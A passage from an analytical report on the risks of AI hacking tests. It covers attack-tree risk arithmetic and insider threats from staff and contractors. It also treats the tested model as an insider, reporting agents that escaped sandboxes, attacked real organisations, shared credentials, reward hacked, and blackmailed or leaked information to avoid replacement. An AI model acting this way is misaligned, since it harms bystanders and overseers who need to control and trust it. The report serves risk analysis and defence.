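| The agent finds a leaked credential (0.05) and can reach an admin interface (0.2) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Root: any of the three** | **0.040** | **0.022** |

The root in the middle column is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.040, a 4% chance per campaign. Suppose the vendor checks before each campaign that nothing can connect to the internet, and the check catches nine in ten open connections. By the countermeasure rule, the chance of an undetected open connection falls to 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, and the root falls to about 0.022.

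A cheap check therefore removes nearly half the risk. Making the proxy ten times harder to break would probably cost far more and would only lower the root from 0.040 to 0.031. Once the check is in place, however, improving it another tenfold would only lower the root from 0.022 to 0.020, so the vendor should turn to the other two branches. Schneier made a similar point about the email encryption program PGP. People argued over the length of its keys, when an attacker could more easily record what the user typed.

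An attack tree can also include accidents, such as leaving egress open. Engineers have long used fault trees, which have the same AND and OR nodes, to calculate how likely a machine is to break down. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) shows that the same mathematics covers attack trees and fault trees.

### When one cause breaks two defences

The 0.01 for the proxy and firewall is right only if the two fail independently. In practice, one administrator password may open both, or one engineer may configure both from the same mistaken diagram. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

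Suppose that 20% of each defence's 0.1 failure probability comes from a shared cause that breaks both, so there is a 0.02 chance that both fail for that reason. The remaining 0.08 for each is independent, so the chance that both fail separately is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. The total chance that both fail is about 0.026 instead of 0.01. The probability at the root of the tree rises to 0.055 without the egress check and 0.038 with it. A vendor that added the check but overlooked the shared cause would think it had cut the risk from 0.040 to 0.022, when the true figure was 0.038.

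The vendor would do better to remove the shared cause than to add more defences. With three independent defences that each fail a tenth of the time, the chance that all fail is 0.001, but if the same shared cause can break all three, the chance is still just over 0.02. The vendor could remove that cause by, for instance, giving the proxy and firewall different administrators and passwords.

*Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) gives an example involving two parts of a satellite antenna. A common cause, with a probability of 0.108, raises one part's chance of failure from 0.019 to 0.187 and the other's from 0.013 to 0.143. If nothing else connects the two parts, the chance that both fail is 0.0031. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities, as if they were independent, gives about a third of that.

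Sometimes the tree already includes the shared cause, but the calculation counts it twice. A small example from Budde and Stoelinga fits the proxy and firewall. Suppose the agent can get past the proxy with either a software flaw or the administrator's password, and past the firewall with either a different flaw or the same password. In their example, the two flaws cost 3 and 4, and the shared step, here the password, costs 1. The usual method counts the password at both nodes and gets a total of 2, but the agent has to steal it only once, so the correct total is 1.

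The error is worse with probabilities. If the flaws and the password each have a probability of 0.1, the usual method gives 0.036. The true figure is 0.109, because the password alone is enough to get past both defences. A vendor using the usual method would put the chance of a successful attack at about a third of its true value.

Budde and Stoelinga offer an algorithm that counts shared steps correctly. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree, but they expect their approach to work in practice. Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on other events. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) treats attack trees as a special case of these networks, which can show a shared cause directly. The logic is harder to see in a network than in a tree, because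 readers have to find it in the tables.

An AND node can also hide a dependence between steps that happen in order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) reports that Qin and Lee hold that the steps under an AND node always depend on each other and follow a sequence, while most of the literature seems to leave it to the engineer to add the order. Qin and Lee's view is the safer assumption for a test environment. The relevant figure for the firewall is its chance of failing once the agent controls the proxy, because a firewall that trusts traffic from the proxy may then stop nothing.

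OpenAI drew much the same lesson from its incident. It now wants several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, and it warns that models may attack the controls themselves. The second point is harder to model because a capable agent may look for a shared cause of failure that would otherwise occur only by chance.

### From one campaign to thousands of runs

Even a tiny risk per run adds up over thousands of runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have obtained internet access and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model got into real organisations' systems. If future runs carried the same risk independently, the chance of at least one such intrusion in 10,000 runs would be 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000, or about 35%. It would pass 50% at around 16,300 runs. These organisations were bystanders, so these figures don't directly measure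 the risk to customers.

The calculation is useful as a warning but not as a forecast. Four of the six runs used the same scenario and hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. Counting incidents instead of runs lowers the 35% to 19%. Three incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the chance in 10,000 runs between 4% and 46%. These figures exclude a fourth incident that Anthropic counted later.

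When two defences share a weakness, an attack that must defeat both is more likely to succeed. Dependence between runs has the opposite effect on the chance of at least one intrusion. If runs share a weakness, such as an open connection, intrusions tend to cluster. For the same average rate, a campaign is then more likely to have no intrusions, but one that has any will probably have several.

Runs can also influence each other, as they did when OpenAI's agents shared techniques and credentials. A rate measured before they began sharing would have been far too low afterwards.

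The runs also differ from one another. Anthropic's six involved three different models, and the average covers scenarios that may have carried very different risks. OpenAI has better evidence on how much the task matters. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in.

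A vendor planning a campaign of very hard tasks with a new model therefore shouldn't rely on an average from easier tasks and older models. It would learn more by counting incidents per scenario or per campaign, and restarting the count when the model or set-up changes.

### Flaws nobody knows about

An attack tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier accepted that an engineer may forget one, and advised having someone else add to the tree, over several months if necessary. This helps with forgotten attacks but not with flaws that nobody has discovered yet. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

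An engineer can still include a leaf for an unknown flaw by describing its effect, such as "The agent makes the package server send requests of its choosing." After agents took over OpenAI's server in June, that leaf deserved a high probability, no matter how many known flaws the company had fixed.

This approach works less well for attacks that combine several harmless things. Few engineers would have drawn a branch for the agents' relay through a screenshot service. OpenAI says that people who assess each weakness separately may miss such combinations.

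An engineer can add a catch-all leaf for everything missing from the tree. A leaf with a value of 0.01 would raise the root of the worked tree from 0.040 to 0.049. There is no good way to choose that value, but the leaf is a reminder that the list is incomplete. The worked tree, for example, covers only the open internet and shared credentials, which are two of the six routes to customer systems.

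Adding any missing route to the tree would raise the figure at the root. So if the leaf estimates are sound, a high figure is good evidence that a test is too dangerous to run, while a low figure is much weaker evidence that it's safe.

### Estimates that are guesses

*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) calls accurate and realistic input values a key bottleneck, and the worked tree shows why. If each of the tree's five original estimates could be half or double the true value, the root could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.115. Branches with several steps are the least certain because their errors multiply. If both the proxy and the firewall are twice as likely to fail as the engineer thought, an attack along that branch is four times as likely to succeed.

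*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* proposes a way to carry such uncertainty through the calculation. *QuADTool* (2024) presents software that does something similar, calculating an interval for the root from confidence intervals for the leaves. Either method represents the uncertainty better than a single figure does, but its result is still partly a guess if the inputs are guesses.

Errors in the estimates often affect decisions less than they affect totals. The egress check lowers the root probability by 60% at the bottom of the range and 29% at the top, so a vendor can be fairly sure that the check is worth doing without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 10%. But it can't use the same tree to promise customers that the risk is below 3%.

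Vendors can measure the values of some leaves instead of guessing them, although this may take a surprising amount of evidence. If a vendor finds no undetected open connections in n campaigns, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Supporting the figure of 0.002 this way would take 1,500 clean campaigns.

Testing the check itself is quicker. The vendor can open connections on purpose and see whether the check finds them. If it finds all 29 out of 29, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least nine in ten. However, connections opened on purpose may be easier to spot than those opened by mistake.

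### An attacker that tries every branch

The cost rule for an OR node assumes that the attacker compares the routes and takes the cheapest. That assumption may fit a thief with a limited budget, but an AI agent can try one route after another, and a vendor may run thousands of agents at once. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach the one it was supposed to attack. Making the cheapest route more expensive won't achieve much if the agents will try the others anyway.

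Schneier anticipates part of this objection when he says that an attacker's skills, money and attitude to risk decide which parts of the tree matter. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* adds that costs based on hiring people to do the work may be wrong for a skilled hacker, and that time may be a more useful measure. But time is also a weak guide to what an agent will do when the vendor has given it a very large budget to find the limit of its ability.

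The probability rule works better. Budde and Stoelinga distinguish the probability of the most likely single attack from the total probability that some attack succeeds. In the worked tree without the egress check, an attacker who could try only one route would have at best a 2% chance of success, while one who tried all three would have a 4% chance. The OR formula gives the second figure, which is the right one for an agent.

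The leaf estimates have to allow for repeated attempts, however. If a single run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw in the proxy, a campaign of a thousand independent runs has a 63% chance of finding it at least once. An engineer who enters the figure for one run in a tree for a whole campaign will get an answer far too low.

The rule for skill is also useful for assessing an agent that tries everything. Rating each route by its hardest step and then taking the easiest route gives the minimum skill an agent needs to get out. A route counts as open if its hardest step is within the agent's ability, however much effort it takes. A route through an unblocked connection to a company with a weak password is therefore open to almost any agent that can hack.

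The vendor cannot easily know the agent's ability in advance, because that is what the test is meant to measure. It therefore has to draw the attack tree for an agent more capable than any it has measured so far.

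## Employees and contractors as insiders

In the worked attack tree, a test was most likely to reach a customer because someone had left egress open by mistake. Agents may escape a sandbox on their own, but employees and contractors decide what it connects to, which safeguards are on and who holds the passwords. Security specialists call these people insiders because they already have the access that an outside attacker would have to obtain.

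### What counts as an insider threat

The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its *Defining Insider Threats* describes the threat as the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, deliberately or not. CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar definition. The university's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) describes the threat as the possibility that someone with past or present access will use that access, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that could negatively affect the organisation.

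Both definitions are about harm to the organisation, so they fit the theft of a chip design better than a badly isolated test. If an engineer's mistake lets an AI agent into a third party's database, the third party bears most of the damage. A vendor that adopts either definition for its test environments should therefore extend it to cover harm to customers and third parties.

Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). A malicious insider means to do harm or to profit, and a negligent one is careless. A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong, because an outsider is using their login.

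CISA also separates negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, from accidents. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a summary from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, suggests that better training or procedures may prevent accidents, while making workers feel more engaged may deter negligence.

### The critical path

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers gave an influential account of how malicious acts develop. A person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a history of breaking rules, and then comes under stress, perhaps from debt, divorce or a missed promotion. The person starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation makes matters worse by ignoring the behaviour or handling it clumsily. The risk of a hostile act grows as these factors accumulate.

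This account is more useful for deciding when to help someone than for predicting who will turn hostile. It is based on people who caused harm, but many others have debts and grudges and never harm their employer. Suppose that 5 of a vendor's 5,000 staff will do something seriously harmful this year, and that a screening programme flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 4 real threats and about 250 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. Any screening for something so rare has the same problem.

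The path also says little about accidents, or about a loyal employee whose password someone has stolen.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding's case only partly fits the critical path. Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors claim he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to the original indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

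Prosecutors described Ding's motive as business ambition rather than grievance. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, they said he took part in investor meetings for one Chinese company and founded another without telling Google. While he was in China, an intern used his badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

The critical path describes concerning behaviours like these, but different parts of a company would normally see each one. Building security has the badge records, the IT department has records of the uploads, and a manager might know about the travel. CISA updated its insider-threat guide in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the guide recommends having a group from several departments combine such information.

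In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and on 1 September sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts.

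Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and that the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies tied to the engineer in October. The case concerns theft from a vendor. The files were about chips and data-centre software, and the charges did not involve harm to Google's customers.

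### Remote workers under false identities

Some insiders are dishonest from the day they apply. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean for its internal AI team. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4's security software detected malware on the new employee's laptop almost at once, and the company said it lost no data.

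North Koreans commonly get remote jobs at US companies by pretending to be in the United States. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping them do this at more than 300 companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers would seem to be in the country, and the scheme brought in about $17 million. Prosecutors did not name the employers, so it is unclear whether any was an AI vendor.

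Chapman's case was mainly about wages, and neither case involved known harm to an AI vendor's customers. But a worker hired this way gets all the access the job provides, which could include control over a sandbox's connections.

### What one person can do alone

The table shows what people in five roles could do if nobody else had to approve their actions. Requiring a second person's approval for the riskiest steps would shorten the second column considerably.

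| Role | What one person can do alone | Asset exposed | Route to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who can switch safeguards off | Run the unfiltered model for any purpose | The model's full hacking ability | Indirect: the model could attack them over the internet |
| Engineer who sets egress rules | Connect a sandbox to the internet or to an internal network | The isolation of the test | Yes, over the internet or a private link |
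| Cloud administrator | Read stored keys, create accounts, join networks, switch off logs | Keys, model weights, perhaps customer data | Yes, and the most direct if the same person also manages product systems |
| Evaluator's employee with pre-release access | Misuse the access or lend it to others | The unreleased model and the test results | Usually only indirect, as for the researcher |
| Data contractor | Leak project details or corrupt training data | The vendor's methods and the model's reliability | Yes, if corrupted data affects the released model |

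A researcher may cause harm without meaning to. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. It also found that staff had dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use for too long. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its models' behaviour in the July incidents.

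The egress engineer and the cloud administrator are the insiders most likely to open a route to customers. The engineer can remove the barrier around a test, but an agent would still have to break into something on the other side. The administrator may also be able to supply the credentials to get in. Without hacking anything, a human administrator could presumably have read the secrets that OpenAI's agents took from its research cloud. Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, but it doesn't say how many still have that access.

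The damage an evaluator's employee could do depends on the evaluator's level of access to the model. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, so an employee could misuse the model but would have no copy to steal. The middle level can include fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data), which an employee might use to weaken the model's refusals. At the highest, the evaluator has the model's weights, which an employee could steal. Deeper access allows better tests, so a vendor can't remove this risk without learning less about its model.

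Data contractors produce or grade the examples that AI vendors train on. The updated CISA guide warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, Security Today reports. A contractor's own security can also fail. Hackers stole a reported four terabytes of data from Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. The stolen data included recruits' personal information, so the breach harmed people outside the AI vendors. The theft also helped other people find a restricted model.

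### Access to an unfiltered model as an asset

An inventory of a vendor's assets would normally list weights, data and passwords, but it should also list the ability to use a model with reduced safeguards. GPT-5.5 exploited flaws in ExploitGym only when its filters were off, so a criminal could gain a great deal from an unfiltered login without removing the model or anything else from the vendor's systems. The victims could be people with no connection to the vendor.

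If a vendor notices that a login is being misused, it can cancel the login, whereas it has no way to recall a stolen copy of the weights.

An incident in April 2026 suggests how access can spread from a contractor's worker to outsiders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group used this person's access and guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor.

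The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, the group chose such tasks to avoid being noticed. The account comes from one unnamed person, though Bloomberg also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. The unauthorised use is credible but unconfirmed, and nobody has reported harm to customers.

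David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him even if nearly all of them were trustworthy. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of passing that access on, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%.

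### A forgotten connection

Suppose an engineer needs to give a single test internet access to download a large dataset, and does it the quickest way, by changing the network rule for the whole environment. The test finishes the next day, but the engineer forgets to change the rule back, and nobody notices because everything still works. Two weeks later, a colleague runs 5,000 hacking tests in the same environment and tells the agents that they have no internet access. One agent can't find its target, tries some other addresses and gets a reply from a real company's system.

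Under CISA's definitions, the engineer was negligent if they knew of a rule about closing connections and ignored it. If they forgot, it was an accident. The colleague did nothing unusual but relied on a description of the environment that was no longer true. Background checks and the critical path would not have helped, because neither person had a motive or showed any warning signs.

One forgotten connection can create a large risk. If intrusions occurred at the rate seen in Anthropic's runs, which is only a rough guide, a campaign of 5,000 independent runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one intrusion.

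Forgotten connections also accumulate. If engineers open 100 temporary connections a year and forget to close one in 50, they will leave an average of two open each year. Research cited in the updated CISA guide found that insider incidents take an average of 81 days to contain. If each forgotten connection stayed open that long, there would be about a 36% chance that at least one was open on any given day. If each permission expired after a day, the chance would be about 0.5%.

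The danger to customers is greater if the engineer's rule also opens a path to the vendor's internal network.

The nearest real parallel is the open connection behind Anthropic's July incidents. That mistake harmed outsiders, and no one has shown that the Ding or Mythos cases did. The public record may not be representative, because theft leads to prosecutions while a vendor can often keep a mistake private. Even so, a vendor that wants to protect outsiders has at least as much reason to guard against engineers' oversights as against spying.

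### Watching staff

A vendor could respond by monitoring its employees more closely, but it would lose a good deal of their trust if it wrongly flagged 250 people to find 4. Mika Aalto, head of the security training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are like "needles in boxes of needles", because almost everyone being monitored is an authorised user doing their job. He also said that monitoring based on fear had failed to change behaviour. His company sells an alternative, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the screening example above supports his first point.

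AI vendors have a further reason for caution, because their employees are among the few people who can warn outsiders that a test is unsafe. An employee who collects documents for a regulator may look much like one who collects them for a competitor. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and had earlier received a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Whichever account is right, his colleagues could reasonably have concluded that raising such concerns was risky.

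Employees do sometimes disagree openly. Anthropic says that many of its employees and some senior leaders signed a 2026 letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. But the company supports that aim, so the letter is not evidence of how Anthropic would treat staff who criticised its tests.

Vendors can avoid much of this downside by monitoring sensitive systems instead of people's conversations. They can record each change to an egress rule, each use of an unfiltered model and each large transfer of confidential files. These records would reveal a forgotten connection and might have exposed Ding's uploads much earlier. They would be less useful against a contractor who used a valid login for ordinary-looking work, as the Mythos group reportedly did.

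Vendors also depend on staff to report their own mistakes. An engineer who finds an old connection they left open can close it in a minute, but somebody then has to check every run that could have used it. If the engineer expects to lose their job over the mistake, they have a good reason to close the connection and tell nobody.

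## The model under test as an insider

In Anthropic's incidents, AI models carried out attacks through connections left open by mistake. A model under test has much in common with an insider. The vendor has given it tools and permission to run commands, and it learns about the test environment as it works. CISA's definition of an insider covers only people, but it is based on authorised access and knowledge, and the model has both.

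### How far the comparison goes

The models most resemble the negligent insider, one of three kinds Morey Haber describes. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no sign of goals beyond those tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents also resembled compromised insiders. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had drawn them away from their assigned work.

However, many defences against human insiders would do little against a model. An employee who misuses a login risks losing a job and perhaps going to prison, but a model has no career to protect. OpenAI shut down the research model that did most of the damage in July, but the prospect of replacement may even provoke misconduct. In June 2025 Anthropic reported on stress tests of 16 models from several developers. ITWeb's *AI breaks through to the other side* quotes Anthropic's finding that some "resorted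 to malicious insider behaviours", such as blackmail and leaking sensitive information, to reach a goal or avoid being replaced.

Anthropic thought those exact scenarios were unlikely in real life. In a summer 2026 update covering newer models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) pointed to a real case with some similarities. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

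A model is also harder to vet than an employee. A company can check an applicant's record before giving them a login, but vendors run many hacking tests before release, when they are still finding out how the model behaves and the tests are part of the vetting. Vendors also can't count on a model's loyalty and have to rely on whatever habits its training has produced.

Models also differ from human insiders in scale, because a vendor may run thousands of copies of a model at once, all starting with the same tendencies. Each copy's behaviour still depends heavily on its task. METR found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests, usually those with impossible tasks, joined the shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it was out of scope.

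Irregular, the evaluator that specialises in hacking tests, describes models in *Addressing Recent Incidents* as "a very different type of risk, with different patterns of benign activity". Companies often catch human insiders by looking for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant scanning the network. But scanning networks and trying passwords is normal work for an agent in a hacking test, and often the only difference between a harmless action and a harmful one is who owns the target. Irregular found that existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity as well.

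A vendor can return a model to the moment before it went wrong, change one detail and see what happens, which no employer can do with a person. Anthropic did this many times with the records of its incidents, and the results help show what makes a model more likely to go beyond the limits of its task.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

The best-supported trigger is a task that the model cannot complete. ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the agents' message board. Some may be very hard, but ExploitGym had warned that a fraction might be impossible, since not every software flaw can be turned into a working attack.

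The same thing can happen in tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and couldn't open the files. The agent tried to get out through the package server but failed.

OpenAI's figures alone can't show that impossibility is the cause, because an agent with an unsolvable task also works for longer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made a more controlled comparison by building deliberately impossible versions of common tests. According to NIST, the US standards agency, some leading models cheated on these in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

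Long runs probably add to the risk, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board if they had longer to reason. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Irregular says its incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns.

One of Anthropic's replay experiments suggests a reason. Anthropic returned Claude Mythos 5 to points just before it took harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, in 55% when the model took one turn in between, and in 40% when it took three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. If a few turns can weaken an instruction this much, a rule stated once at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

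The content of the instruction also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. In unchanged replays, it went on to act against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business barely lowered the rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was read-only. An explicit note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but had assumed that it had permission.

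This fits OpenAI's finding that its production set-up reduced attacks on surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The set-up included instructions, written for its coding product Codex, that encourage the model to stay within bounds. Research tests use shorter, more general instructions. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that clear limits could prevent many attempts. Telling an agent which targets it may attack also shouldn't make it worse at attacking them.

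Anthropic now asks its outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it can see is fake, whereas "You should not access the internet" still works as an instruction. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. A reliable way for the model to give up would also help. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

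### Training that rewards cheating

Impossible tasks explain when models go out of bounds, but not why they do so instead of reporting failure. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards its successes. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for the related habit of working out what the grader will reward and adjusting behaviour to suit. Several vendors' models have reasoned about their graders in this way during training without being prompted to.

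OpenAI found reward hacking in the training of the models involved in its incident, along with the related use of tools it hadn't meant to provide. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the set-up to get the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the result. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the tools provided couldn't do. It took administrator control of its environment to change the time, and was again rewarded. In a later review, OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common as one of the training runs went on.

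Anthropic tested the link directly in an experiment it described in August 2026. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments with loopholes. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had judged the rest exploitable. Anthropic then put the trained model through simulated scenarios, some based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Another language model made up the result of every command, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated internal and external systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons.

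As controls, Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on the model as it was before the extra training and on several of its released models. None misbehaved as much as the model with the extra training. In September, Anthropic published figures for a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%), while eight other Claude models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. Anthropic had kept the technical steps easy, so the gap reflects willingness more than skill.

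The experiment is good evidence that training can create this behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of it in real incidents came from such training. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the loopholes from that of extra training in general. Training a model for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would help separate the two, but Anthropic's August post mentions no such control. Loopholes were also more concentrated in the 80 environments than in the mix Anthropic used for its products. An April review of that mix flagged just over one environment in ten, for problems that included broken tasks as well as loopholes.

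Research outside the companies' production systems has produced similar findings. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, found some of the same effect, as its title indicates.

Anthropic has also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour and has not found a single cause, but it now regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and its alignment test results were only slightly worse. It now thinks that leaving out those tasks probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually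 badly behaved.

### Current rates

Anthropic's newer models do better on most of its tests, though results vary widely between models. The table gives figures the company published in September. The first two rows come from simulations, and the third comes from replays of the Mythos 5 incident, starting at the point where that model committed to publishing malicious software.

| Test | Behaviour counted | Share of runs or replays |
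|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no solution in scope (Anthropic) | At least one severely harmful action | Mythos 5: 82%; Opus 4.8: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 33%; Opus 5: 31%; Sonnet 5: 12% |
| Coding work that requires leaving the sandbox (Anthropic) | An attempt to leave | Sonnet 4.6: 70%; Mythos 5: 59%; Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Replay of the Mythos 5 incident (Anthropic) | Going ahead on the next turn | Mythos 5: about 77%; Opus 4.8: about 20%; Mythos 5.1: about 15%; Opus 5: 0% |

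The rows measure different things, so figures can't be compared across them. Within each row, the best and worst models differ by a factor of at least six, so a vendor can't infer one model's behaviour from another's, even when it trained both. The models' ranking can also change with the situation. In replays of the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

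The figures also don't predict how often models will attack real systems. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's simulations give far higher rates because they combine an impossible task with an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour. Those rates describe what a model may do when everything goes wrong at once, which was rare in Irregular's simulations.

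Another weakness of simulations is that models can recognise them. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, every model that did serious harm had first correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. A model might be more careful with real people, or it might conclude that they are fake too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

A finding of zero escape attempts calls for the same caution. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's simulated coding work, but Anthropic also discloses that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a real sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

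### The dispute over cause

At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic regarded its incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models. On this view, the models attacked real companies because they believed their instructions, which described everything around them as simulated.

A month later, Anthropic described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: recklessness and motivated reasoning, which here means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. In September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

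Anthropic bases this change partly on a comparison. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The original had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copies had not read the instructions saying there was no internet access, which would give a model that trusted them a reason to doubt such signs.

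A second experiment suggests that a mistaken belief that the outside systems were not real does not fully explain the model's behaviour. The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing malicious software, with clearer evidence that the outside systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on in about 45% of replays with or without the extra evidence. It did abandon that route when a line in the output stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

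Irregular takes a different view of an incident in one of its own tests. An invented company's name turned out to match a real website, and models from a few of Irregular's customers attacked the site. Irregular says the site lacked several common security practices, so most leading models could easily have broken into it. It therefore doesn't think the incident reveals anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour.

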